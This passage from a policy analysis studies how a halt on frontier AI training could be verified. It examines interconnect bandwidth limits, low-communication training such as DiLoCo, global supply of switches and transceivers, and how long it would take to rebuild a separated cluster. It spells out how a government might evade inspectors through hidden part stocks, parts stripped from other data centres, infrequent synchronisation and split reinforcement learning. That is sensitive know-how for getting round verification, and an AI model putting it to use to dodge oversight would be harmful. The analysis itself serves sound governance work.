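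Training therefore needs about 100,000 times as much traffic as inference. Scher and Thiergart's estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 1.5 million times as much. The two studies almost agree on training traffic, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume that accelerators generate text much faster. Under either estimate, a traffic limit could block ordinary training without affecting inference.

### A test of bandwidth limits

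An interconnect limit caps how fast groups of accelerators can exchange data. Inspectors would need such a limit on the front-end network. The "fixed set" described earlier was the first version of this idea.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a limit using a very small cluster of two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 accelerators, joined by one 100-gigabit Ethernet link. They trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model for 400 more steps, and did the same with a smaller model of a different design. For comparison, they had other models answer text requests and generate images and short videos. Software on the servers measured the traffic every 15 seconds.

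Training sent an average of 1 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while answering text requests sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a hard limit of 1 megabyte a second, or an alarm if more than 2 gigabytes cross the link in an hour. Image generation came closest to the hard limit, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second. One of their ordinary training runs moved over 10 terabytes, which would take 116 days at 1 megabyte a second instead of about an hour and a half at 2 gigabytes a second.

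The limit would need adjusting for real hardware. By their own estimate, a busy 72-accelerator node serving DeepSeek-R1 needs 1.44 megabytes a second, slightly more than the limit allows. Loading the model at the limit would take more than 15 days. They suggest making exceptions for rare bursts, or having inspectors check each model on a trusted server before it goes into the cluster.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin list several weaknesses in the method:

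- The owner controls both the software and the hardware it runs on, so the prototype is "trivially spoofable".
- The test used four accelerators and small models, whereas companies often spread a single model over dozens of accelerators.
- The software watched only the main network connection and the links inside each server, so it would miss traffic on any other channel.
- The limit can't show which model a cluster is running, and it doesn't prevent training inside a single node.
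- Some methods train only a small fraction of a model's parameters, which reduces the traffic.

Physical separation helps most with the first weakness, because an owner can't falsify the readings of a switch that is in a warehouse. The front-end network would still need a limiter that the owner can't alter. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that another group, Amodo, has built a prototype that limits each tray of accelerators through network cards with their own processors. They also expect a reasonable limit to slow training by a factor of about 100, so an owner who accepted the limit and trained for longer would need about 25 years to finish a 90-day run.

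### Training with less communication

That factor assumes the usual method of training. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried it with 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their alarm still detected the run because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second. However, a hard limit on transfer speed would delay this kind of run much less than an ordinary one. At 1 megabyte a second, the transfers would take 28 hours, compared with 116 days for the ordinary run.

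*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest completed run of this type among recent publications, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. In each round, they computed for 20 minutes, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates, so the accelerators were computing about 94.5% of the time. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, almost half the limit in MIRI's draft agreement.

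The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text. It scored lower on some other tests, including HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data and methods differed, so we can't tell from these scores how much the slow network reduced performance. Llama 2 also dates from 2023 and is far less capable than the models that a halt would be meant to stop.

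Google's tests are better controlled but use smaller models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) compares the newest version of DiLoCo with ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. With eight groups, the new method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth, and the models performed about equally well. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, gives average scores of 64.1% for the new method and 64.4% for the ordinary one. He also reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have been over the same links.

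Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes the run with the largest model, in which the company Macrocosmos trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 separate A100s in five American data centres. Macrocosmos divided the model between the participants instead of giving each a whole copy. It reports about 65% of the speed of accelerators in one place, not counting the pauses to synchronise, which took up 18% of the time. It stopped the run early, after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, because of the cost. The run therefore shows that the system worked at this size, but not that it could produce a good model.

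Infrequent exchanges also make training less efficient. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the longer the copies train alone, the further they drift apart and the less useful their combined update becomes. More groups make the problem worse. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one group to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as one tightly connected cluster. Google's nearly equal scores are compatible with this loss, because test scores rise slowly with compute and a small difference in scores can reflect a large difference in compute.

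Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet is probably feasible at frontier scale but unlikely to reach that scale this decade. The largest such runs it found used about a thousandth of the computing used to train Grok 4, a frontier model from xAI. It doubts the method will reach frontier scale mainly because small companies and volunteers will struggle to gather enough accelerators. It also expects frontier companies to avoid the method because they can build better data centres. Neither reason would apply to a government breaking a halt, because it would already have the accelerators and could not use the better data centre while the switches were in storage.

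Low-communication training could also combine several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt run could be spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. An agreement would therefore have to limit traffic between data centres as well as within them.

### What a single rack could train

The time a rack needs for a training run is:

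training time = operations in the run ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that an accelerator achieves in practice, and 40% is a common assumption for large runs. A measured speed already reflects utilisation. According to the Russian trade-press report *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), Nvidia achieved 1,060 trillion operations a second per accelerator while training a 2-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 GB300s, equivalent to 40% of a peak of 2,650 trillion. At that speed, a rack of 72 would reach about 7.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second.

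Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs over the internet have used up to 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A frontier run is about a thousand times larger, at roughly 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, if the estimate for Grok 4 is used as a reference. Frontier training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year, so the largest runs of 2026 may have been several times larger than Grok 4's.

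The table applies Nvidia's measured speed to three groups of accelerators that could stay connected under different rules. Google's chips may be slower or faster, so the last row is only a rough estimate.

| Accelerators still joined | 10<sup>22</sup> operations | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (one Nvidia tray, with the rack's own switches removed) | 27 days | 7.5 years | About 4,500 years |
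| 72 (one Nvidia rack) | 1.5 days | 152 days | About 250 years |
| 9,216 (one Google Ironwood pod) | 17 minutes | 28 hours | About 2 years |

A single Nvidia rack could therefore exceed the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in MIRI's draft within five months. In a test with short texts, Nvidia reached 1,258 trillion operations a second per accelerator, and at that speed the rack might take only 128 days. It would probably have enough memory. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would need about 10.7 terabytes plus working space. With 288 gigabytes per accelerator, the rack would have 20.7 terabytes.

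Runs of this size can still produce useful models. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run with 18 trillion tokens, in which 23 billion of the model's parameters are active for each token. This run would take about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or just over a year on one rack. DeepSeek-R1's 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take about 20 months. Better algorithms would make such runs more dangerous over time. Storing the scale-out network would therefore do little to enforce a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and inspectors would need to monitor individual racks as well. Storing the network would be far more effective against frontier-scale runs, provided the racks were isolated.

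Alternatively, 100 racks could cooperate but synchronise rarely. If every eightfold increase in the number of groups multiplies the computing needed by 1.5, the racks would need about 2.5 times as much computing as a single cluster, so they would do the work of about 41 properly connected racks. They could complete 10<sup>24</sup> operations of ordinary training in less than four days. A run equivalent to Grok 4's would take about six years, compared with two and a half years if all 100 racks were properly connected.

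The result is more worrying for the 911-rack cluster from the earlier example. With its network intact, it could complete a run of 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 100 days. With rare synchronisation, the same extrapolation gives a penalty of 3.8, so the run would take just over a year. Storing the switches and transceivers would therefore delay the run's completion by about nine months but not prevent it.

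This estimate is close to a worst case because it assumes that exchanging updates takes no time and that the efficiency loss grows smoothly far beyond the sizes anyone has tested. The 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> run would be more than 1,000 times larger than Covenant-72B. A run that large could have problems that don't appear in smaller ones, although a government with a year to spare could solve some of them.

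A strict limit on the front-end network would make such a run much harder. At 1 megabyte a second, sending one full set of updates for a 671-billion-parameter model would take more than 15 days, so a year would allow only about two dozen exchanges. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek's V3, a model of that size, needed about 235,000 training steps, which would mean 470 exchanges even with 500 steps between them. But Lidin and colleagues compressed their updates by a factor of more than 146, so a bandwidth limit alone can't guarantee that such a run will fail. Inspectors would also need to look for regular exchanges between racks that are supposed to be serving users independently.

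### Why reinforcement learning is harder to block

These estimates mostly concern pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of existing text. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a trained model's reasoning. They have the model attempt many problems, score the attempts and adjust its parameters to make the successful ones more likely.

Much of the work is generating the attempts, which is inference. Epoch AI explains that generating text takes less arithmetic than learning from it but more accelerator time, because memory speed limits generation. The accelerators that generate attempts can use a copy of the model that is a few updates out of date, so they don't have to wait for each new version. In INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained this way, the computers generating attempts used four times as much computing power as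 those adjusting the model. Only about a fifth of the computing therefore went into the part of the process that involves combining gradients.

To inspectors who measure only bandwidth, a rack generating attempts would look much like one answering customers, because both take in text and send text out. The main difference is that the rack generating attempts needs new versions of the model from time to time, which would look like repeated model loading. If inspectors had to approve each model before it was loaded onto a rack, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest for ordinary loading, they could block these updates or at least notice them.

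Requiring approval for models before they are loaded would not stop reinforcement learning inside a single rack, because the model's attempts and the weight updates never cross the outside network. A halt would leave existing frontier models in place, so the owner could start from one of them instead of spending months on pretraining. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open how much a model could improve this way under an interconnect limit. Until someone measures it, an agreement that relies on separate storage would also need a way to check what each rack is computing.

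## How quickly could withheld switches and transceivers be replaced from the market?

A government with power over a transceiver factory could probably replace one large cluster's stored transceivers within weeks, although ordinary buyers in 2026 may wait more than a year. The example cluster of 65,536 accelerators needs at most 393,216 transceivers, about 0.6% of the fast transceivers expected to ship in 2026. Switches are harder to replace for a country that doesn't design its own switch chips. Storing the parts therefore gains little time unless an agreement also covers production, sales and spares.

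### How many transceivers the industry makes

Market researchers sort transceivers by speed. A 400G module carries 400 gigabits a second, an 800G module 800, and a 1.6T module 1,600. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026) reports that over 42 million modules of 400G or faster shipped in 2025, up more than 80% on 2024. Vallo, in *Optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints*, cites the research firm Yole Group's figure of over 55 million. According to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026), makers shipped almost 20 million in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of about 80 million a year.

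TrendForce's *AI Data Centers Ignite a Laser Shortage Wave* (2025) covers only modules of 800G or faster, and forecasts a rise from 24 million modules in 2025 to nearly 63 million in 2026. Forecasts for 1.6T modules differ most. In June, Cignal AI expected more than 10 million in 2026. By August, Citi expected 22 million, according to 张's *AI算力需求快速增长 光模块企业上半年业绩亮眼* (2026). The table combines these counts, so its figures are approximate.

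| Speed | Shipped in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 400G | 18 million or more | 15 to 20 million |
| 800G | Up to 24 million | 41 to 53 million |
| 1.6T | Few, mostly late in the year | 10 to 22 million |
| All three | 42 to 55 million | About 80 million |

At TrendForce's figure of 63 million modules a year, the world's factories would make the example cluster's 393,216 modules in 2.3 days. The thinned-out network's modules, about 75,000 in total, would take ten hours.

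Rebuilding many clusters would be much slower than rebuilding one. At six modules per accelerator, a million accelerators would need 6 million modules, or five weeks of world output. Google's design needs fewer. I-Connect007's *Google’s High-Speed Interconnect Architecture to Push 800G+ Optical Transceiver Share Past 60%* reports TrendForce's estimate that nearly 4 million TPUs will need over 6 million modules, about 1.5 each. Re-equipping all 20.2 million of the world's frontier accelerators would take 30 to 121 million modules, or six months to two years of output. Storing parts separately could do much more to delay a general return to training than to stop a government that wants one cluster.

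### Who makes the transceivers and switches

Chinese companies make most of the world's transceivers. Cignal AI's *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026) puts revenue from data-centre optical components at $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Chinese companies took about 60% of that, including 34% for Innolight and $1.1 billion for Eoptolink. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) puts the Chinese share of units at nearly two-thirds. The largest American makers in its 2025 ranking are Coherent, with about 17% of revenue, and Lumentum, with about 6%.

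American companies lead in switch chips. Cisco announced a chip in February 2026 to compete with Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric*. Cisco's chip handles 102.4 terabits a second, enough for 128 ports of 800 gigabits. The example cluster would need 2,560 switches with 128 ports each, instead of 5,120 switches. Most AI clusters still use the previous generation. According to Dell’Oro Group's *Data Center Switch*, 800-gigabit models make up the vast majority of Ethernet switches in AI back-end networks, and 1.6-terabit models were due to ship in volume from the second half of 2026.

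Nvidia, Cisco, Arista and HPE in the United States sell complete switches, as do Celestica in Canada, Accton in Taiwan, and Huawei and H3C in China. Public unit counts are scarcer for switches than for transceivers, so shipments can only be estimated roughly. If five-sixths of the 63 million fast modules went into 64-port switches, as in the example network, makers would ship about 800,000 such switches in 2026. The real number could easily be half or double that. Sales figures also suggest that one cluster is a small order, since its 5,120 switches would cost about $341 million, roughly ten days of revenue for Arista alone.

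### Why ordinary buyers have to wait

Demand for fast data-centre optics exceeds supply by roughly 30%, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX*. The research firm LightCounting, cited in the same piece, found that cloud companies have gone from two or three suppliers to between five and seven. The companies have to test each new supplier's modules before relying on them.

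Lasers are the most visible bottleneck. Many fast modules use electro-absorption modulated lasers, which combine a laser with a fast shutter on one chip. TrendForce reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had reserved so much of the leading suppliers' capacity that lead times stretched beyond 2027. TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* estimates that demand for Lumentum's lasers exceeded its capacity by about 30% in 2025. Some newer modules use one simpler laser for several channels, but Vallo points out that this only moves the pressure to the makers of those lasers and to the factories that align them.

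The lasers are made of indium phosphide, a crystal that gives off light much more efficiently than silicon. China has required export licences for indium phosphide since February 2025. *China's InP export trickle leaves the AI optics bottleneck intact* (2026), a post on the technology blog Borecraft, says China approved about 4,000 wafers for export in late May 2026, its first batch of the year, and that the price of a six-inch wafer had risen from about $1,400 to $5,000. Vallo thinks raw wafers matter less than the shortage of factories able to turn them into reliable lasers. Those factories can't expand quickly because the machines that grow the laser layers are on back order.

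Most modules also contain a digital signal processor, which cleans up the electrical signal. Chinese module makers buy these chips mainly from Broadcom and Marvell, but buyers can reserve them in bulk. In August 2026, I-Connect007 reported that the optics company Crealights had secured 10 million chips in advance, enough for 25 example clusters at one chip per module. "Linear" modules omit the processor but need a more capable switch chip.

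Quinn's *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers* describes a draft American ban on new models of Chinese transceivers, which Reuters reported in August 2026. The ban could cut American buyers off from their Chinese suppliers. Counterpoint Research thinks Western makers could not take over the Chinese volume within 12 to 24 months. Cignal AI doubts the ban will take effect, but says replacing that volume would take years and expects assembly and testing, rather than lasers, to be the hardest stage to expand. Both estimates are for replacing more than half of world supply, so a government that needs 0.6% of that supply and can push its order to the front of the queue would wait much less time.

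### Four ways to replace the stored parts

Suppose an agreement requires the parts to be stored but controls nothing else, and the government breaking it can give orders to companies on its territory.

The simplest route would be to buy new parts, which would work as well as the old ones. If Innolight's share of units matches its 34% share of revenue, it makes 393,216 fast modules in about a week. A reasonable guess is that replacement would take two to eight weeks, including time to choose the right types, test them and ship them.

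Diverted modules would leave some trace, because another customer would receive fewer. The Standard's *Zhongji Innolights H1 2026 net profit surges 24 times* reports that Innolight earned 39.6 of its 41.8 billion yuan of revenue abroad in the first half of 2026. Cignal AI estimates that over 60% of Innolight's business is with large American cloud companies, so an American customer might be the first to notice. Market statistics would not reveal the diversion, because Cignal AI's and Yole's totals for 2025 differ by 13 million modules, 33 times what the cluster needs.

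The queue for switches and transceivers might also shorten once a halt began, since nobody would be fitting out new training clusters. Lawful orders would continue for data halls that serve users, and a cheater could hide purchases among those orders. Dell'Oro, quoted by IEEE ComSoc, expects AI to drive more than half of the growth in front-end switch sales over the next few years.

A government could also take parts from ordinary data centres. The example cluster's transceivers amount to about 2% of the 400G modules shipped in 2025 alone. IEEE ComSoc says changing a transceiver takes two minutes, so 200 technicians could remove 393,216 in about eight working days. Collecting and sorting everything might take two to six weeks. Most of the modules would run at half the original speed, and customers of the stripped data centres would lose service.

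Some data centres would yield fewer switches than others. IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* describes a network design that uses about 69% fewer switches than a fat tree and that Amazon now uses in most of its new data centres. An Amazon executive says the layout does not suit AI training, but technicians could rewire the switches they took from it. Telecom networks are a poorer source because many of their plug-in modules are designed for long distances and use more power, and removing them would interrupt internet service.

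Older, slower switches and transceivers would be easier to find, and using them might slow training by less than the difference in rated speed. In Scher and Thiergart's Llama example, gradient traffic averages about 8 gigabits a second per accelerator, about a twelfth of the capacity of a 100-gigabit link.

Suppose that in a 100-day training run, the accelerators spend 90 days computing and 10 waiting for data over an 800-gigabit network. At 400 gigabits, the waiting doubles and the run takes 110 days. At 200 gigabits it takes 130 days, and at 100 gigabits it takes 170. Engineers could shorten the wait by overlapping communication with computing. Models that exchange more data would be delayed more. Some older modules would also need adapters or different network cards.

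Stocks hidden before the agreement would be the fastest source. When news of the possible American ban broke, Schuman (2026) suggested in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* that it might be time to stock up, so a company would have had an innocent reason to buy extra. A company that built ten similar clusters and ordered 10% more parts than it needed would own a complete network for an eleventh. The transceivers would be easy to hide, but the switches would take up much more room. Until someone moved the parts, only old purchase records would show that they existed.

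The delays in the table are rough estimates, and they exclude the time needed to install the parts.

| Route | Delay | Speed lost | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| New purchases with government priority | 2 to 8 weeks | None | Missed deliveries to other customers |
| New purchases through the normal queue | A year or more in the 2026 market | None | Orders and payments |
| Parts from ordinary data centres | 2 to 6 weeks | About 10% in the illustration, at 400G | Service failures, many workers and lorries |
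| Slower equipment from dealers and storerooms | 2 to 12 weeks | 10% to 70% longer runs in the illustration | Many small purchases |
| Hidden stocks | Days | None | Little beyond old purchase records |

### Unequal delays for China and the United States

China could requisition transceivers from factories on its territory, although Innolight and other makers have moved some production to Thailand and Indonesia. It would have more trouble replacing switches if American companies stopped selling it switch chips. The United States would have less trouble getting these chips as long as Taiwan keeps manufacturing them.

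American transceiver makers are smaller, but they could supply one cluster. If Coherent's share of units matches its 17% share of revenue, it would need about two weeks to make a full set, though some of its factories are in China. Applied Optoelectronics had $81 million of data-centre optical revenue in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would need more than a year to fill the same order, which is worth $346 million.

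China has closed part of the gap in switch chips. Its specialist maker, Centec, reported revenue of only 248 million yuan and a loss of 17 million in the first quarter of 2026 (盛科通信, 2026). It spent 123 million on research, about half its revenue. A company that small is not close to replacing Broadcom in the market.

Huawei is further ahead and already uses its own switch chips in its CloudMatrix system. *超节点系列报告一* (陈 and 李, 2026), a report for the broker Dongwu Securities, describes integrated systems from Huawei, Alibaba and Sugon as close to the leading international products in communication speed and several other measures. Brokers have an incentive to be optimistic about the companies they cover, and performance within one of these systems doesn't prove that China can make enough switches to connect many of them.

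A government in a hurry could still use a slower chip. A chip handling 25.6 terabits a second, a quarter of the new Cisco chip's capacity, could provide 64 ports of 400 gigabits. China could then connect the whole example cluster at half speed with 5,120 switches, or at full speed with two such networks side by side. With slower switch chips, China would need more equipment and power, and perhaps some extra months of production, but it could still build the cluster.

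Each country can also restrict the other's supplies. Quinn finds that Chinese companies dominate module assembly and the basic materials, while Western companies supply the lasers and processors in between. China could withhold rare earths needed for optical isolators, small parts that shield a laser from reflections. Cignal AI calls the result of such retaliation "mutually assured destruction". In a dispute serious enough to end a halt, both sides would probably have to rely on the components they already held, so the size of those stocks could matter more than either country's factories.

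The nuclear debate suggested that both sides should need the same time to reverse a separation. Storing only transceivers would favor China, which could replace them sooner than the United States, while storing only switches would favor the United States. If inspectors stored both, each side would lack at least one part it can't easily replace at scale, but negotiators would still have to compare the two countries' stocks and factories to estimate the delays.

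### What else an agreement would have to control

Switches are the best part to track. A register would have to cover perhaps a million switches a year, compared with about 80 million transceivers, and only a few companies design switch chips. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it into a numbered switch, much as has been proposed for accelerators. Controls on the signal processors used in transceivers would be less reliable, because linear transceivers don't use them.

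Transceiver makers could report every large sale by customer and serial number. A data hall that serves users would have to justify its orders by its size and failure rate. If the rule covered only 800G modules, slower ones would remain available, but extending it down to 100G would cover a great deal of ordinary commerce. The parties might leave some slower modules untracked to keep the register small enough to maintain.

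The agreement would need a separate limit on spares, because a cloud company with 20 million modules in service that kept 2% in reserve would have 400,000 spares, enough for the example cluster. It would also have to count retired equipment until someone destroyed it.

Even under complete market controls, a government could still take switches and transceivers from its own data centres. For a single cluster, the controls might therefore extend the delay to only two to six weeks, plus installation, though they would also make the attempt harder to hide. They would do more to prevent a country from rebuilding dozens of clusters, since that would require large amounts of new production.

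Power transformers take longer to replace, although removing them would also stop permitted work. In recent years, utilities have commonly waited two to four years for the largest ones, which are built to order, and often a year or more for smaller ones. But the example cluster needs only about 44 of the smaller ones, which a government could take from a factory or another customer's building site. It could also move the racks to a building that already has enough power. Either would mean moving many tonnes of equipment, which outsiders would notice more easily than a container of transceivers.

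## How long would it take to put a cluster back together?

A government with hidden parts and several hundred trained technicians might have the example cluster of 65,536 accelerators training again in about ten days. If it first had to find replacements for the stored parts, it would more likely take two months, and a poorly prepared owner might need six months. A frontier training run on this cluster would then take another three months or so. Early warning therefore usually matters more than how long refitting takes.

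### The order of the work

The owner has to obtain the parts, put the switches back in their racks, insert the transceivers, reconnect the fibres, test the links and restart the training software. Some of these jobs can overlap, and while the parts are in transit, managers can recruit crews, print cabling plans and prepare the training data. The accelerators are still running, so engineers can also replace faulty ones in advance. But nobody can test the whole network until the last switch is installed, and full-scale training has to wait for that test.

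Reassembly time is the longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another:

parts supply = retrieval or replacement, whichever is quicker

reassembly time = (preparation or parts supply, whichever takes longer) + installation + final tests and repairs + restart

A government that breaks the agreement could retrieve the parts by getting into the store and driving them back, which might take a day or two if it owns the store. A foreign custodian could refuse to release the parts, but the government could then buy or requisition others, probably within two to eight weeks for one cluster. Once replacing the parts is faster than retrieving them, a stronger lock on the store would not add any further delay.

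### Timings from real clusters

The best-known fast build is Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI equipped with 100,000 H100s. Musk wrote in a September 2024 post that the work took 122 days "from start to finish" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Nvidia (2024), which supplied the accelerators and the network, gives the same total and says training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Both companies had an interest in making the build look fast. Kennedy's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* also gives 122 days, but the server maker Supermicro sponsored his tour of the site.

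Independent reporting suggests that the whole cluster took longer to get working. Musk announced in July 2024 that training had started on 100,000 accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk fires up ‘the most powerful AI cluster in the world’*. But in late September, about two months later, Semafor cited people with knowledge of the matter who said xAI had only that week brought all 100,000 online at the same time. Sceptics quoted by TechRadar pointed to the time needed for debugging and to a shortage of electricity. A separated cluster would not face the electricity shortage, because its racks would have kept their power and cooling.

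Supercomputer moves give a better idea of how the time divides between physical work and testing. In 2015 the US National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) moved its Edison machine from Oakland to Berkeley, California. Edison had 5,586 computing nodes in 30 cabinets, according to Berkeley Lab. *Edison and Cori Status Update* (Jacobsen, Butler and Declerck) reports that staff switched it off on 30 November and finished the physical move on 7 December. Reassembly and testing ended on 23 December, according to Zhao's *Edison Update* (2016), and users returned on 4 January.

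The physical move therefore took a week, and the remaining integration and tests took 16 days. Some of that time went on a storage upgrade and new scheduling software, which a rebuilt training cluster might not need. The new building's power supply then caused three outages within two months. In an earlier move, in 2000, NERSC relocated several systems with less than a week of downtime, but only after more than a year of planning (NERSC 2000). A government could shorten the delay in the same way by secretly planning reassembly before deciding to go ahead.

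Large AI clusters also have faults when they are new. When the AI company Imbue set up its cluster, about 10% of the machines failed to boot. The causes included miswired cables and broken power supplies. The cluster had more than 12,000 connections, and Imbue warns that a single unreliable one could slow an entire training run.

Newer networks tolerate such faults better. Khashab and colleagues call the network perhaps the hardest part of a new cluster to get running quickly, but in a test on 60 Nvidia servers, bandwidth fell by only 11% when they disabled 10% of the links between switches. The owner of a rebuilt cluster could therefore start training before crews had traced every bad link. Faults in the links between accelerators and their first switches are more serious, because in many designs they cut the accelerator off from the network.

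### A fast, a middle and a slow case

No published source gives a time for refitting a separated cluster, so the figures below are an original estimate. They cover the full three-layer network, with 5,120 switches and 393,216 transceivers, and are based on three assumptions: the fibres have stayed in place with their ends capped, each technician does eight hours of productive work a day, seven days a week, and crews start once all the parts have arrived.

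In the middle case, installing 393,216 transceivers at 5 minutes each takes 32,768 hours of labour. The 5,120 switches, at 2 hours each, add 10,240 hours, for a total of 43,008. A team of 300 technicians, working a combined 2,400 hours a day, would finish in about 18 days.

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of parts | Hidden stock | Purchases with government priority | The same, with delays |
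| Parts supply | 2 days | 28 days | 56 days |
| Preparation, in parallel | Done beforehand | 10 days | 30 days |
| Technicians | 600 | 300 | 150 |
| Minutes per transceiver | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Working hours per switch | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Installation | 4 days | 18 days | 72 days |
| Final tests and repairs | 3 days | 14 days | 40 days |
| Restart | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days |
| **Reassembly time** | **10 days** | **63 days** | **175 days** |

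The fast case uses IEEE ComSoc's figure of two minutes to change a transceiver. The longer times also allow for unpacking each module and inspecting and cleaning the fibre end. The middle figure for testing is close to Edison's 16 days. The other figures, including the number of technicians a government could find, are guesses.

To see which assumption matters most, we can start from the middle case and change one at a time to its fast or slow value:

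| Assumption changed | Total with the fast value | Total with the slow value |
|---|---|---|
| Parts supply | 45 days | 91 days |
| Final tests and repairs | 52 days | 89 days |
| Number of technicians | 54 days | 81 days |
| Minutes per transceiver | 55 days | 77 days |

Parts supply matters most of the four factors, although this ranking depends on the ranges chosen. It is also the easiest for an agreement to influence. A government can secretly double its crews, but limits on spares and sales would make a hidden stock harder to assemble. In the first row, the hidden stock saves only 18 days because preparation still takes ten days.

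If the parts arrive in steady deliveries, the crews could install most of them on arrival, which would shorten the middle case to about six and a half weeks. The work may take longer than the middle case if it has to stay secret, because 300 people entering a data centre every day are hard to hide.

### Whether a rebuilt cluster would keep running

A cluster that passes its tests may still break down often at first. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster of 800 accelerators that had 13 faults in its first month of full operation, five in the second and three in the third. In *SIGMA* (2025), the longest uninterrupted run on about 1,400 to 2,000 accelerators rose from 24 to 80 hours over five months. Both clusters were entirely new, whereas a separated cluster would have old accelerators and a disturbed network. Optics normally cause only a small share of failures. According to *SHIFT* (2025),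 the Chinese company Alibaba attributes 6.7% of its training failures to optics and 9.1% to network cards.

Estimates of how often links fail differ about thirtyfold. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's finding that 0.057% of the links between network cards and switches fail each month. At that rate, the example cluster's 65,536 such links would produce about 37 failures a month, or one every 20 hours. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for training, repeats an estimate that assumes links last five years on average, which would give the example cluster a failure about every 40 minutes. Alibaba's rate comes from real operation and is more credible for a settled network, but newly refitted links would probably fail more often.

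How much failures delay a training run depends on how fast it recovers. If a failure stopped the cluster every 20 hours and delayed the run by an hour each time, a 100-day run would take 105 days. With a failure every 40 minutes and a ten-minute recovery, it would take 125 days, plus the time to redo any lost work. *SIGMA* reports that automation cut recovery from two and a half hours, when operators restarted jobs by hand, to an average of about ten minutes. With the manual process, a cluster that failed every 40 minutes would spend most of its time idle.

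Automatic recovery is now common enough that early faults would probably lengthen a run, not prevent it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records 99 failures during a large reinforcement-learning run, 89 of which software resolved without human help. A software bug hid some network-card failures, so the job stalled until a timer ended it.

### From reassembly to breakout

Breakout time also includes the training run itself. According to *MCCL*, large runs last "weeks or months". *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026), a paper on optical parts, mentions in passing a run of about a month. Meta's OPT-175B, an older model, needed more than 105 restarts at an average of one every 14 hours, which implies a run of about two months. These figures are a poor guide to any particular cluster, because how long a run takes depends on its size. At the speed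 Nvidia measured for its GB300s, the example cluster would need about 100 days for a run the size of Grok 4's.

| Operations in the run | Training time | Breakout, fast case | Breakout, middle case | Breakout, slow case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 2 days | 12 days | 65 days | 177 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 17 days | 27 days | 80 days | 192 days |
| 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 100 days | 110 days | 163 days | 275 days |

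Fast reassembly makes up less than a tenth of the breakout time for the largest run, but most of it for the smallest. However, an owner who wanted only a small run might leave the parts in storage and train over the front-end network, unless inspectors had limited that network.

The owner could also begin training before the cluster was fully reassembled. If the racks synchronised rarely and worked at about a quarter of their normal efficiency, they would complete almost 16 days' worth of ordinary training during the 63 days of reassembly. That would cut the breakout time for the largest run from 163 days to about 147, provided the crews did not disturb the running machines.

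Reinforcement learning might not require reassembly at all. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online essay on verification, considers a developer that has hidden about 5% of its computing power in secret data centres. Its declared servers could generate a model's attempts at problems, while the secret ones calculated the updates to the model. According to the essay, this might be about as efficient as normal training. If so, breakout time would begin with the reinforcement learning run rather than with reassembly, and storing parts separately would delay only pretraining.

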